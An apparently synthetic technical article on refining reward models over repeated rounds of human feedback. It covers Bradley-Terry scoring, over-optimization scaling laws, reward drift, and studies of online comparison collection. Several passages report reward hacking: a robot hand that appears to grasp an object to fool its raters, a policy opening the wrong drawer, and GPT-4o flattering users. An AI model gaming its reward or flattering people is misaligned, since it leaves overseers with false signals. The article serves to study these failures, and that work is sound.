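# Refining a learned reward model round by round with human judgements of how well it captures a concept

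## What it means for a reward model to capture a concept

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and reward. The system acts, each action receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Researchers call the system being trained the *policy*. For a chatbot, the policy is a language model and each trial is a whole written answer. For a robot arm, the policy turns camera images into movements. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT this way, by giving the model a prompt, rating its responses against a set of reward signals, and updating it to produce more responses like the highly rated ones.

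The result then depends on where the score comes from. A short program can check a sum or the result of a chess game, but no such program exists for good writing, one of the tasks that *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) calls "fuzzy". If a program rewarded varied sentence length, a wide vocabulary and few clichés, a policy could supply all of them and still produce a bad story, even though those features may well go along with good prose in existing books. Readers can usually pick the better of two stories without being able to state the rule they used. More generally, people find good behaviour easier to recognise than to demonstrate or to write down as a reward function, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists among the attractions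 of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard family of methods here.

A *reward model* puts that recognition into a form that training can use. It is usually a language model that developers have trained or prompted to predict human judgements, and it stands in for people, who could never read every output of a training run. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, explains that the reward model plays the role that a fixed environment plays in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers train it on human preferences. The trained model can therefore be wrong.

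A reward model captures a concept to the extent that it ranks outputs as people who know the concept would rank them. That extent depends on which outputs it is ranking. A model can rank one collection of stories almost perfectly and still do poorly on stories written by a policy trained against it.

### From comparisons to scores

People are poor at giving marks out of ten. Casper and colleagues note that such scores are often badly calibrated and take more effort than a simple choice, so the most common form of feedback is a comparison: here are two answers, which is better? The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns a pile of such choices into scores. It assumes that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

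$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ can be any number, gives the form that reward models use:

$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance either way. A lead of 1 raises the higher scorer's chance to 73 per cent, a lead of 2 to 88 per cent, and a lead of 3 to 95 per cent.

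To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Here $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable parameters. For each comparison, with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points below. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons, which means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

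The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. The formula also treats disagreement between people as noise. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63 to 77 per cent, among raters and between raters and researchers, in three well-known RLHF projects. Where people's tastes really differ, the learned reward favours the majority's. Finally, a comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was. In an example from the same survey, behaviour A is always worth 1 to a judge, while behaviour B is worth 10, but the judge overlooks B's merit 60 per cent of the time and counts it as 0. A wins most of the comparisons, even though B's average value is 4 by the judge's own valuation.

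### The loop and its notation

Let $C$ be the target concept, the quality people want, such as good short-story writing. We can observe $C$ only through experts' judgements of particular cases. Let $P_0$ be the starting policy. Experts judge some of its outputs, and developers fit the first reward model $R_1$ to these judgements, $H_0$. Round $k$ of the loop then runs as follows.

1. Train a policy $P_k$ to score highly under $R_k$.
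2. Draw fresh outputs from $P_k$ and collect expert judgements $H_k$.
3. Fit a revised reward model $R_{k+1}$ to the judgements gathered so far.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes almost exactly this cycle for pairwise comparisons. $H_k$ can also hold ratings, written critiques or examples of good work, and $R_k$ can be a prompted language model or a piece of code.

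Step 1 usually includes a leash. Developers train the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(P_k \,\|\, P_0),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best solution has a simple form, on which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, build a study of robot training:

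$$P_k(y \mid x) \propto P_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R_k(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each output's old probability is multiplied by the exponential of its score, so any mistake in the score goes into the exponent.

### What people can judge

People can look at outputs, at the reward model's own verdicts and criteria, or at the behaviour of a policy trained on it.

Judging outputs comes closest to $C$, because an expert picks the better of two stories without being influenced by $R_k$. The basic measure of a reward model is its agreement rate, the share of pairs that $R_k$ orders the same way as the expert. Disagreements show where the errors are but not why they occur, and the rate covers only the outputs that were sampled. It also misses any error that the experts cannot see. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Raters watched it on flat renderings, and it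 learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object, which looked the same on screen as reaching for it. A reward model that always agreed with those raters would have rewarded the hand for failing to grasp the object.

People can also directly inspect $R_k$'s rankings, the rubric it applies, or the reasons it writes out if it is a language model that explains itself before scoring. An editor who sees that a rubric awards points for "vivid adjectives" can object before any training happens. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a language-model judge's verdict depends on how it interprets and applies the rubric, so the scores can be bad even when the rubric is sensible.

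Checking verdicts in bulk can also hide a reward model's failures on hard cases, as the robot study showed. Luo and colleagues tested Robometer, a reward model that scores video frames of robots at work, on a task in which a robot arm must open the middle of several drawers. Given a random success and a random failure by the untrained policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Wrong-drawer runs made up only about one failure in six. In most of the others the robot made little progress, which is easy to mark down, so those cases raised the average.

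Judging a policy trained on $R_k$ reveals errors that nobody thought to test for, because the training is in effect a search for outputs that $R_k$ scores too highly. But it is expensive, and a disappointing $P_k$ does not by itself show that $R_k$ is at fault, because the result also depends on the choice of algorithm and the amount of computation. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce.

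A healthy-looking $P_k$ does not show that the reward model captures the concept either. When Luo and colleagues trained the drawer policy on Robometer's scores, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer openings rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer openings roughly unchanged. Because success rose in both runs, the success rate alone would not have revealed the increase in wrong-drawer openings.

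OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The testers' judgement of the policy was good evidence that something was wrong, but it did little to identify the problem, because they had not named flattery and some were more worried about tone and style.

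### Over-optimization, drift and self-grading

*Over-optimization* is training against a reward model for so long that its score keeps rising while experts judge the outputs to be worse. Expert judgement first rises and then falls, and researchers have measured this curve closely enough to fit a law to it. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), early training runs produced strings of empty lines, random characters and broken-off word endings, all with inflated rewards. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a less obvious case in legal reasoning, where training made the answers longer and non-committal, with more citations and jargon, while accuracy on 84 held-out items fell. Accuracy fell because answers reached the length limit without giving a verdict in the required format, so the model's legal knowledge may not have declined.

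Reward scores alone don't show whether a reward model has captured a concept. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) compared policies trained on different reward models. The reward model with the highest average score during training produced the worst policy, and the one with the lowest produced the best. This is unsurprising because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so averages from different reward models aren't directly comparable.

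*Reward drift* can mean two things. The first is that $R_k$ stays fixed while the policy's outputs move away from those $R_k$ learned from, so its accuracy drops. The second is that $R_k$ moves away from $C$ as developers refit it each round. This can happen despite fresh labels because the policy determines which outputs the experts see. Casper and colleagues warn that features $R_k$ overrates become more common in the new data and features it underrates disappear, until there are no good alternatives left to compare. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives a mathematical account. Each output earns reward now and also changes the next reward model, but standard training ignores the second effect. Under the paper's assumptions, retraining can then reinforce the errors that earned the reward. In its small-scale tests, this was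 most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preference.

*Rater drift* is a change in the experts' standard as they see more outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed it among people grading language-model outputs, who needed criteria to grade but had to grade to find out what their criteria were. If that happens between rounds, $H_0$ and $H_3$ describe slightly different concepts, and a reward model fitted to both learns a blend of the two. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises but does not settle the question of whether the standard has changed or people are only reacting to the particular outputs in front of them.

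*Self-grading* means that a model, or a close relative of it, judges the model's own outputs or its own version of the target concept. This is already done at scale. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's policy also serves as its reward model, working from a rubric. The worry is that a model will miss the same flaws when grading that it missed when writing. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes policies and evaluators that adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

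### An example with invented numbers

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a panel of editors wants better short stories. The editors compare pairs of stories from $P_0$, and a developer fits $R_1$ to most of the comparisons and holds out 100 pairs as a test. $R_1$ agrees with the editors on 80 of the 100. In 60 of the test pairs, one story is plainly broken because it stops halfway or contradicts itself, and $R_1$ agrees with the editors on 54 of these. It agrees with them on 26 of the other 40, which are close calls. $R_1$ has also learned to weight similes heavily, because the better stories from $P_0$ happened to contain more of them.

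The developer now trains $P_1$ against $R_1$. The stories improve for a while and then fill up with similes. The editors judge 100 new pairs of stories from $P_1$, and $R_1$'s scores match their choices on only 55.

| Pairs | Easy pairs right | Close calls right | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ on stories from $P_0$ | 54 of 60 | 26 of 40 | 80 of 100 |
| $R_1$ on stories from $P_1$ | 18 of 20 | 37 of 80 | 55 of 100 |

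$R_1$'s score fell by 25 points, partly because the comparisons got harder. $P_1$ writes fewer broken stories, so fewer pairs are easy. If $R_1$ had kept its old success rate of 65 per cent on close pairs, it would have got 52 of the 80 right and scored 70 overall, a loss of 10 points. It got only 37 right, a little worse than guessing, because when both stories are full of similes, the editors now tend to prefer the one with fewer. The other 15 points were lost because training pushed the stories towards the kind that $R_1$ misjudges. With 100 pairs, each total has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so the 25-point drop is too large to be chance, but a score of 55 is hard to tell from 50.

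$R_1$ will always score 80 on the original 100 pairs, since neither the model nor the set of pairs changes. A developer who tracked that score would see it stay at 80 while the stories got worse.

The editors label several hundred more pairs from $P_1$, and the developer fits $R_2$ to the old and new labels together. Agreement is back at 79 on another 100 pairs from $P_1$ that were kept out of the fitting. This shows that the refit worked for $P_1$'s stories. The developer next trains $P_2$ against $R_2$, and nobody knows yet how well $R_2$ will agree with the editors on $P_2$'s stories.

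### Why accuracy on old outputs misleads

The exponential formula shows how bad this can get. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $P_0$ produces a certain flaw once in 1,000 outputs, and that $R_1$ scores the flawed outputs $5\beta$ above all the others, which score alike. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the flaw by $e^5$, or about 148, so it appears in 13 per cent of outputs. A test set of 100 old pairs holds 200 outputs, and four times out of five none of them would have the flaw.

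Measurements show that a reward model can be much less accurate on the policy's answers than on a public collection, even before any training against it. Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model in place of human judges and trained several weaker ones to imitate it. The one trained only on a public collection of other models' answers got 76 per cent of pairs right on that collection, but 59 per cent on answers from the policy it was about to train. Another, trained only on that policy's answers, got 63 per cent right on the public collection and 66 per cent on the policy's answers. Choosing between them by accuracy on the public collection would have selected the model that was less accurate on the answers it would have to score. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and how well the trained policy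 performs.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that if a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited comparisons of the first policy's outputs will in general give the wrong fit for later policies. Their remedy keeps the old labels but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. In a summarisation test judged by another model, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 59.6 to 71.7 per cent. Much of that gain came from changing the penalty on policy drift so that it kept each policy close to the previous one, which gave 67.5 per cent even with the reward model unchanged.

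A reward model does not always become less accurate as a policy trains against it. Agnihotri and Kapoor, of the company FuturixAI, trained a small language model (the policy) on mathematics problems with a larger model as the judge, and checked the judge on 25,600 of the policy's answers during training. The gap between the judge's reward and actual correctness stayed stable through 100 training steps, but the run was short and the judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy. In a second run, on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, while 17 per cent were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor could measure the gap throughout training because a program can automatically check every answer to a mathematics problem against an answer key. Measuring it for good writing would require asking the experts again.

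## Collecting new human comparisons as the policy changes

In the simplest version of the loop, the trained model only produces new outputs, and people do all the judging. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind built this version for video games and simulated robots in 2017. Later projects changed the task, the scale and the pace of the rounds, but kept much of the basic design.

### Comparing clips while the policy trains

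In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies using only people's choices between short clips of the policies' behaviour, and did not show the policies the game's score or any other programmed reward.

Three processes ran at the same time, without waiting for each other. In the first, the policy acted and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward. In the second, the system cut the recorded behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and showed them in pairs to a person, who could pick the better clip, call them equal or decline to judge. The third refitted the reward model to all the choices so far and supplied the new version for training the policy. The reward therefore kept changing while the policy was learning from it.

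The reward model predicts a reward $\hat r_t$ for each moment $t$, and a clip's score is the sum over its length. The chance that a person prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$ is then the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the two sums:

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in A} \hat r_t - \sum_{t \in B} \hat r_t\Big).$$

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for rater error by assuming that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, however obvious the choice. This keeps every predicted probability between 5 and 95 per cent.

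They fitted an ensemble of three networks, each to its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged the normalized outputs. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people the ones on which the three predictions varied most. On some tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

People answered questions most frequently at the start of training. When training had run twice as long, they were answering about half as many per unit of time. The early questions gave the policy a usable reward to start learning from, and the later ones covered behaviour it hadn't yet learned when training started.

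The experiments used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Most answers took three to five seconds, so each task needed between half an hour and five hours of a person's time. On the robot tasks, the policies came close to ones trained on the true reward. The Atari results were uneven. In Qbert, the policy trained on human choices never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, learning from human choices beat the same algorithm trained on the game's own score, because raters gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, and less than an hour of their time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function.

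Christiano and colleagues tested whether later comparisons mattered by repeating the training with comparisons gathered only at the beginning. In this test, a program made the choices using the true score. The reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. This is probably because clips from early in training show many lost points and few won ones. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) likewise found persistent exploitation of the reward model only when the researchers froze the human feedback.

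This result is easier to get in Atari, where a rater can see on the screen that nobody is scoring. New comparisons would not have corrected the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object, because the raters couldn't see the failure.

### Weekly updates to a chatbot

The AI company Anthropic ran a slower version of the loop on language models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn, and to pick the more helpful and honest one. The helpfulness data came in three batches:

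- 44,000 comparisons of replies from the starting model;
- 52,000 comparisons of filtered replies, where the model usually wrote 16 and an early reward model picked the best;
- 22,000 comparisons of replies from policies trained by reinforcement learning, which Anthropic replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks.

At each update the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model on the mixture, and then trained a new policy from the original starting point.

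They thought the early data held too few excellent replies for a reward model to learn the difference between good and very good. They had already seen this weakness in a split-half test, in which they divided their comparisons in two, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave the higher score. The test needs no new human judgements, but it misses any error that both reward models share.

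Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with the online data. Training those policies had also involved about 20 per cent more comparisons and better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test with two policies trained with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One set of comparisons came entirely from the starting model, and the other drew equally on all three batches. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixed data, so the kind of comparison matters as well as the number. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixed data consisted of filtered replies, which require a reward model but no retrained policy.

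The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74 per cent of held-out pairs from the starting model, 70 per cent of pairs of filtered replies and 67 per cent of pairs from the retrained policies. As in the invented example of the editors, some of this decline may have occurred because the replies in each pair were closer in quality. Bai and colleagues read it that way, and they are probably right, since the model had trained on all three kinds of data. People also find such pairs hard to judge, which is one reason later projects give raters critiques written by a model. But the crowdworkers' preferences among the new policies didn't match the reward model's predictions, and the change in the policies' outputs explained a significant part of the mismatch.

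Reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, which leaves less to compare, so Anthropic gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once. The pool of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought its quality had probably improved. Some of the apparent benefit of later data may therefore have come from better crowdworkers.

### How far a policy can go before its reward model fails

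A weekly schedule might be far too slow or needlessly fast, depending on how long a policy can train against a fixed reward model before that model becomes unreliable. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose preferences counted as correct. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90 per cent of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

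They did this in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the policy alone, has it write $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One riddle in the study asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, whose proxy score was almost four times as high and whose gold score was −0.34. With 30,000 it landed on a pothole, which the gold model liked even more than the sponge. Single questions jump around like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves:

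$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the average gold score, set to zero for the starting policy and measured in standard deviations. The subscripts stand for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning. The distance $d$ is $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)}$, where $P$ is the optimized policy and $P_0$ is the starting policy. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. All logarithms are natural. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the gold score rises early on, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Both depend on the reward model's size and training data.

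To find the peak under reinforcement learning, set the slope of $R_{\text{RL}}$ to zero:

$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} \quad \text{and} \quad R^* = \beta d^*.$$

With the invented values $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, $\alpha/\beta - 1 = 2$, so the peak comes at $d^* = e^2 \approx 7.4$, which is a KL divergence of about 55. The gold score there is $0.2 \times 7.4 \approx 1.48$. If training continues to $d = 15$, the score falls to about 0.88. At $d = e^3 \approx 20$ it is back to zero, its value before training.

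Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted, so they may not hold elsewhere. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Still, the best-of-$n$ formula came from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and correctly predicted results up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score and the policy is trained on comparisons without a separate reward model.

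In these experiments, the KL penalty described earlier acted like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings.

They also used the formula to estimate the value of repeated rounds. Suppose that $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, that distances add up, and that a fresh reward model restores the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ every time. Each round earns $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \log(d/k))$, and $k$ of them earn

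$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

The gain over a single round is $\beta d \log k$. In the example, splitting the distance of 7.4 into four rounds raises the final score from 1.48 to about 3.5. If each round instead ran to its own peak, the final score would be 1.48 times the number of rounds. The score can't keep growing this way indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to stop holding at some number of rounds.

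The extra rounds help only through $\beta$. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to the reward model scoring outputs unlike those it was trained on, a problem that fresh comparisons can correct. They link $\alpha$ to noise in the reward model's scores. If noise and true quality are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a two-point rise in proxy score brings only a one-point rise in true quality. This noise slows progress but doesn't reverse it, and in this analysis new rounds don't reduce its effect.

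### Diminishing returns from one policy's outputs

Collecting more comparisons in the first round is an alternative to adding rounds, but the returns shrink fast. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises that quantity by 0.42, and going from 6,000 to 60,000 raises it by another 0.37. For the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well. On either curve, each further gain of the same size requires about ten times as many comparisons or more.

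Their theory explains why. If the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, then the gain from training is at most

$$s\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed and $p$ is the chance that a given answer suits a given prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the best of that many random draws is only slightly better than the best of a tenth as many. The bound also suggests how long a leash the data can support: $K$ should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

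All the answers in this experiment came from one fixed model, and the proof assumes that nobody chose the pairs using information about which answers are good. Collecting new comparisons for each policy deliberately breaks that assumption, because each new policy writes more of the kind of answer that earlier comparisons favoured. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work, so their curve is the baseline that new rounds have to improve on. Getting more information from each judgement might also help. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, and some later methods ask for written feedback instead.

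### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds under controlled conditions in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the judgements in place of humans. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the researchers collected judgements on 1,000 prompts, refitted the reward model and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds of each design, mostly with eight random seeds.

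Over-optimization shrank over successive rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below that of an average answer once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same KL divergence in every design that restarted the policy, and the learned score tracked the gold score more closely. Most of the improvement had come by the third round, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of learned and gold scores rather than the averages, the two still moved apart at high KL divergence in every round.

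This is very different from the steady gains in Gao and colleagues' formula. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the best design in the study reset the policy to its starting point each round, so its distances did not add up across rounds as the formula assumes.

Commercial developers continue this process for much longer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a conversational model between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after launch, with sustained gains in how much people used it. Engagement is easy to measure every round, but it's a different target from good conversation, and there is no gold score to check whether the two diverged.

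### Whether to keep the old comparisons

Wolf and colleagues tried training each reward model on the newest comparisons only, on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and on everything collected so far. Training on everything worked clearly better than the other two. The sample did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone, which suggests that most of the advantage came from having more data. The advantage may be smaller in a well-funded project, because a single round in this experiment supplied only about 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance.

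Newer comparisons also helped, even without more data. A fourth-round reward model trained only on the newest comparisons had no more data than the first-round one, but the policy trained on it did much better. Wolf and colleagues also tried to keep information from earlier rounds by averaging either the scores or the internal parameters of reward models from different rounds. With the smaller reward models, this did about as well as using the latest one.

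In this experiment every old label was correct by definition, so keeping it could do no harm. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studied a case where the comparisons favoured biased answers, and training pushed the share of such answers towards 100 per cent. In each further round, the researchers had the best policy so far write four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts and asked GPT-4.1 to rank them. They added the rankings to the old data, trained a new reward model and restarted the policy. The bias grew about as fast in rounds two and three as in round one, and more slowly in round four. The loop largely suppressed it only in round five, once the bias in the pooled data had fallen. Keeping the early, biased comparisons in the data probably delayed this. Reducing the bias also sacrificed some of the improvement in answer quality.

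For the case where retraining reinforces errors despite correct new labels, Gauthier and colleagues propose a repair. Suppose that a policy writes an overrated answer and an expert then marks it down. The next reward model will give such answers less. A policy that took this future cost into account would maximize

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\ I(x,y) \rangle.$$

Here $r$ is the current reward, $I(x,y)$ is the shift in the reward model's parameters if that answer had slightly more weight in the next training set, and $\bar g$ is the direction of shift that would raise the policy's average reward. The term in angle brackets measures how far the two point the same way. For the overrated answer the second term is negative, which discourages the policy from producing it. Gauthier and colleagues approximate this term with little computation, and in tests on a language model with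 1 billion parameters their version produced better-aligned answers than standard repeated training. The argument depends on the experts catching the error. If they overrate an answer too, the next reward model will rate such answers more highly, and the same term could make the policy write more of them.

### Whether to restart the policy

Restarting discards what the last policy learned, except for what the comparisons preserve. Wolf and colleagues found restarting worthwhile anyway. Policies that continued from the previous round started far from the original model and had already absorbed the first reward model's mistakes. They over-optimized again in round two and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Their answers had also become less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer different answers to learn from. Starting each round partway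 between where the last policy began and where it ended gave steady improvement, especially with the larger reward model, but it could not fix the runs that had gone furthest wrong.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, got excellent results without restarting at all. Their team at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter model on choices from a much larger reward model, which was itself trained on real human feedback. They compared several schedules, including these:

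| Schedule | When new comparisons arrive | What happens to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | All at once, from the starting policy | Trains once |
| Periodic | Every 25,600 comparisons | Restarts each time, with all data kept |
| Online | Every 64 comparisons | Continues |

Restarting more often gave better results, but each restart meant training two models again, which soon became impractical. The online schedule avoids this by adjusting both models slightly after every batch. When the reward model's uncertainty was also used to choose which answers to compare, online training with fewer than 20,000 choices matched offline training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices collected this way would match a billion collected offline, but this extrapolates far beyond their results.

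Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed. The algorithm rewards an answer by its predicted chance of beating another answer, minus one half. If the better answer has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it gets +0.2 and the worse one gets −0.2. To prevent collapse, Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number to both rewards, which they call an "affirmative nudge". With a nudge of 0.01, the rewards become +0.21 and −0.19. Training then stayed stable without a lower learning rate. They also kept the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions, so that it could change a lot over the whole run but only a little at a time.

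The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Wolf and colleagues trained their policies for 6,000 steps against one fixed reward model before correcting it, and by then the damage was hard to undo. The online schedule corrected the reward model after every 64 choices. Most likely, continuing to train the same policy is safe when corrections arrive before it has changed much, although the models and algorithms also differed too much to be sure. In both experiments, the simulated judge that supplied the comparisons also scored the final policies. Real people make mistakes and change their minds, which neither experiment could detect.

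### Getting by with fewer new judgements

A loop that needs an answer after every batch is hard to run when the judges are busy experts. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, tried to keep the reward model current without new human judgements. They paused training, had the current policy answer prompts from an old collection of about 75,000 human comparisons, and measured how closely each new answer resembled the two old ones in style. They then fine-tuned the reward model on the 2,000 closest comparisons and resumed training. This resembles Ackermann and colleagues' reweighting of old pairs, except that it discards the less relevant pairs.

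Krishna and Sahoo tested four ways of choosing the 2,000 comparisons, with Gemini 1.5 Pro judging the results. After two rounds, all four beat ordinary training with a reward model fitted to 2,000 comparisons, winning 53 to 59 per cent of the time. Against ordinary training with a reward model fitted to all 75,000, two won 55 per cent of the time and two won 41 per cent. The filter that won 59 per cent in the first test was one of the two that won 41 per cent in the second. The experiment used a small, old policy (GPT-2 medium), two rounds and no human evaluation, so it's hard to say more than that the idea works sometimes. Also, if the policy starts producing a kind of bad answer that appears nowhere in the old comparisons, no filter can find a judgement of it.

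Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, ask people only about the pairs most likely to need human judgement. A language model labels every pair in a dataset, and a reward model learns from those labels. The researchers then sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support each label. Strongly supported labels usually belong to easy pairs and are correct, so they stay. If the scores strongly contradict a label, it is usually wrong, and the system reverses it automatically. People judge pairs from between these extremes, and the cycle repeats. On two public datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of summaries, this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6 to 7 per cent of the human work.

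Christiano and colleagues chose their questions by disagreement within an ensemble, but this method uses disagreement between a reward model and its own training labels. It would miss a mistake that the language model makes consistently, because the reward model would learn the mistake and match the labels. Xu and colleagues check for this by showing people a small sample of the pairs where the reward model and the labels agree most. Their datasets were fixed, whereas in a repeated loop the policy would keep producing new pairs, and the reward model would have to identify the doubtful ones among outputs from a policy trained to score well on it.

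## Using a trained model to help people judge

In the loops described so far, the trained model wrote the outputs and people judged them without help. This works badly when an output takes hours to read or its errors are hard to see, as they were for the raters who watched the robot hand. A second trained model can help by summarising the output, looking up facts or pointing out flaws, while a person still makes the judgement.

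### Recursive reward modelling

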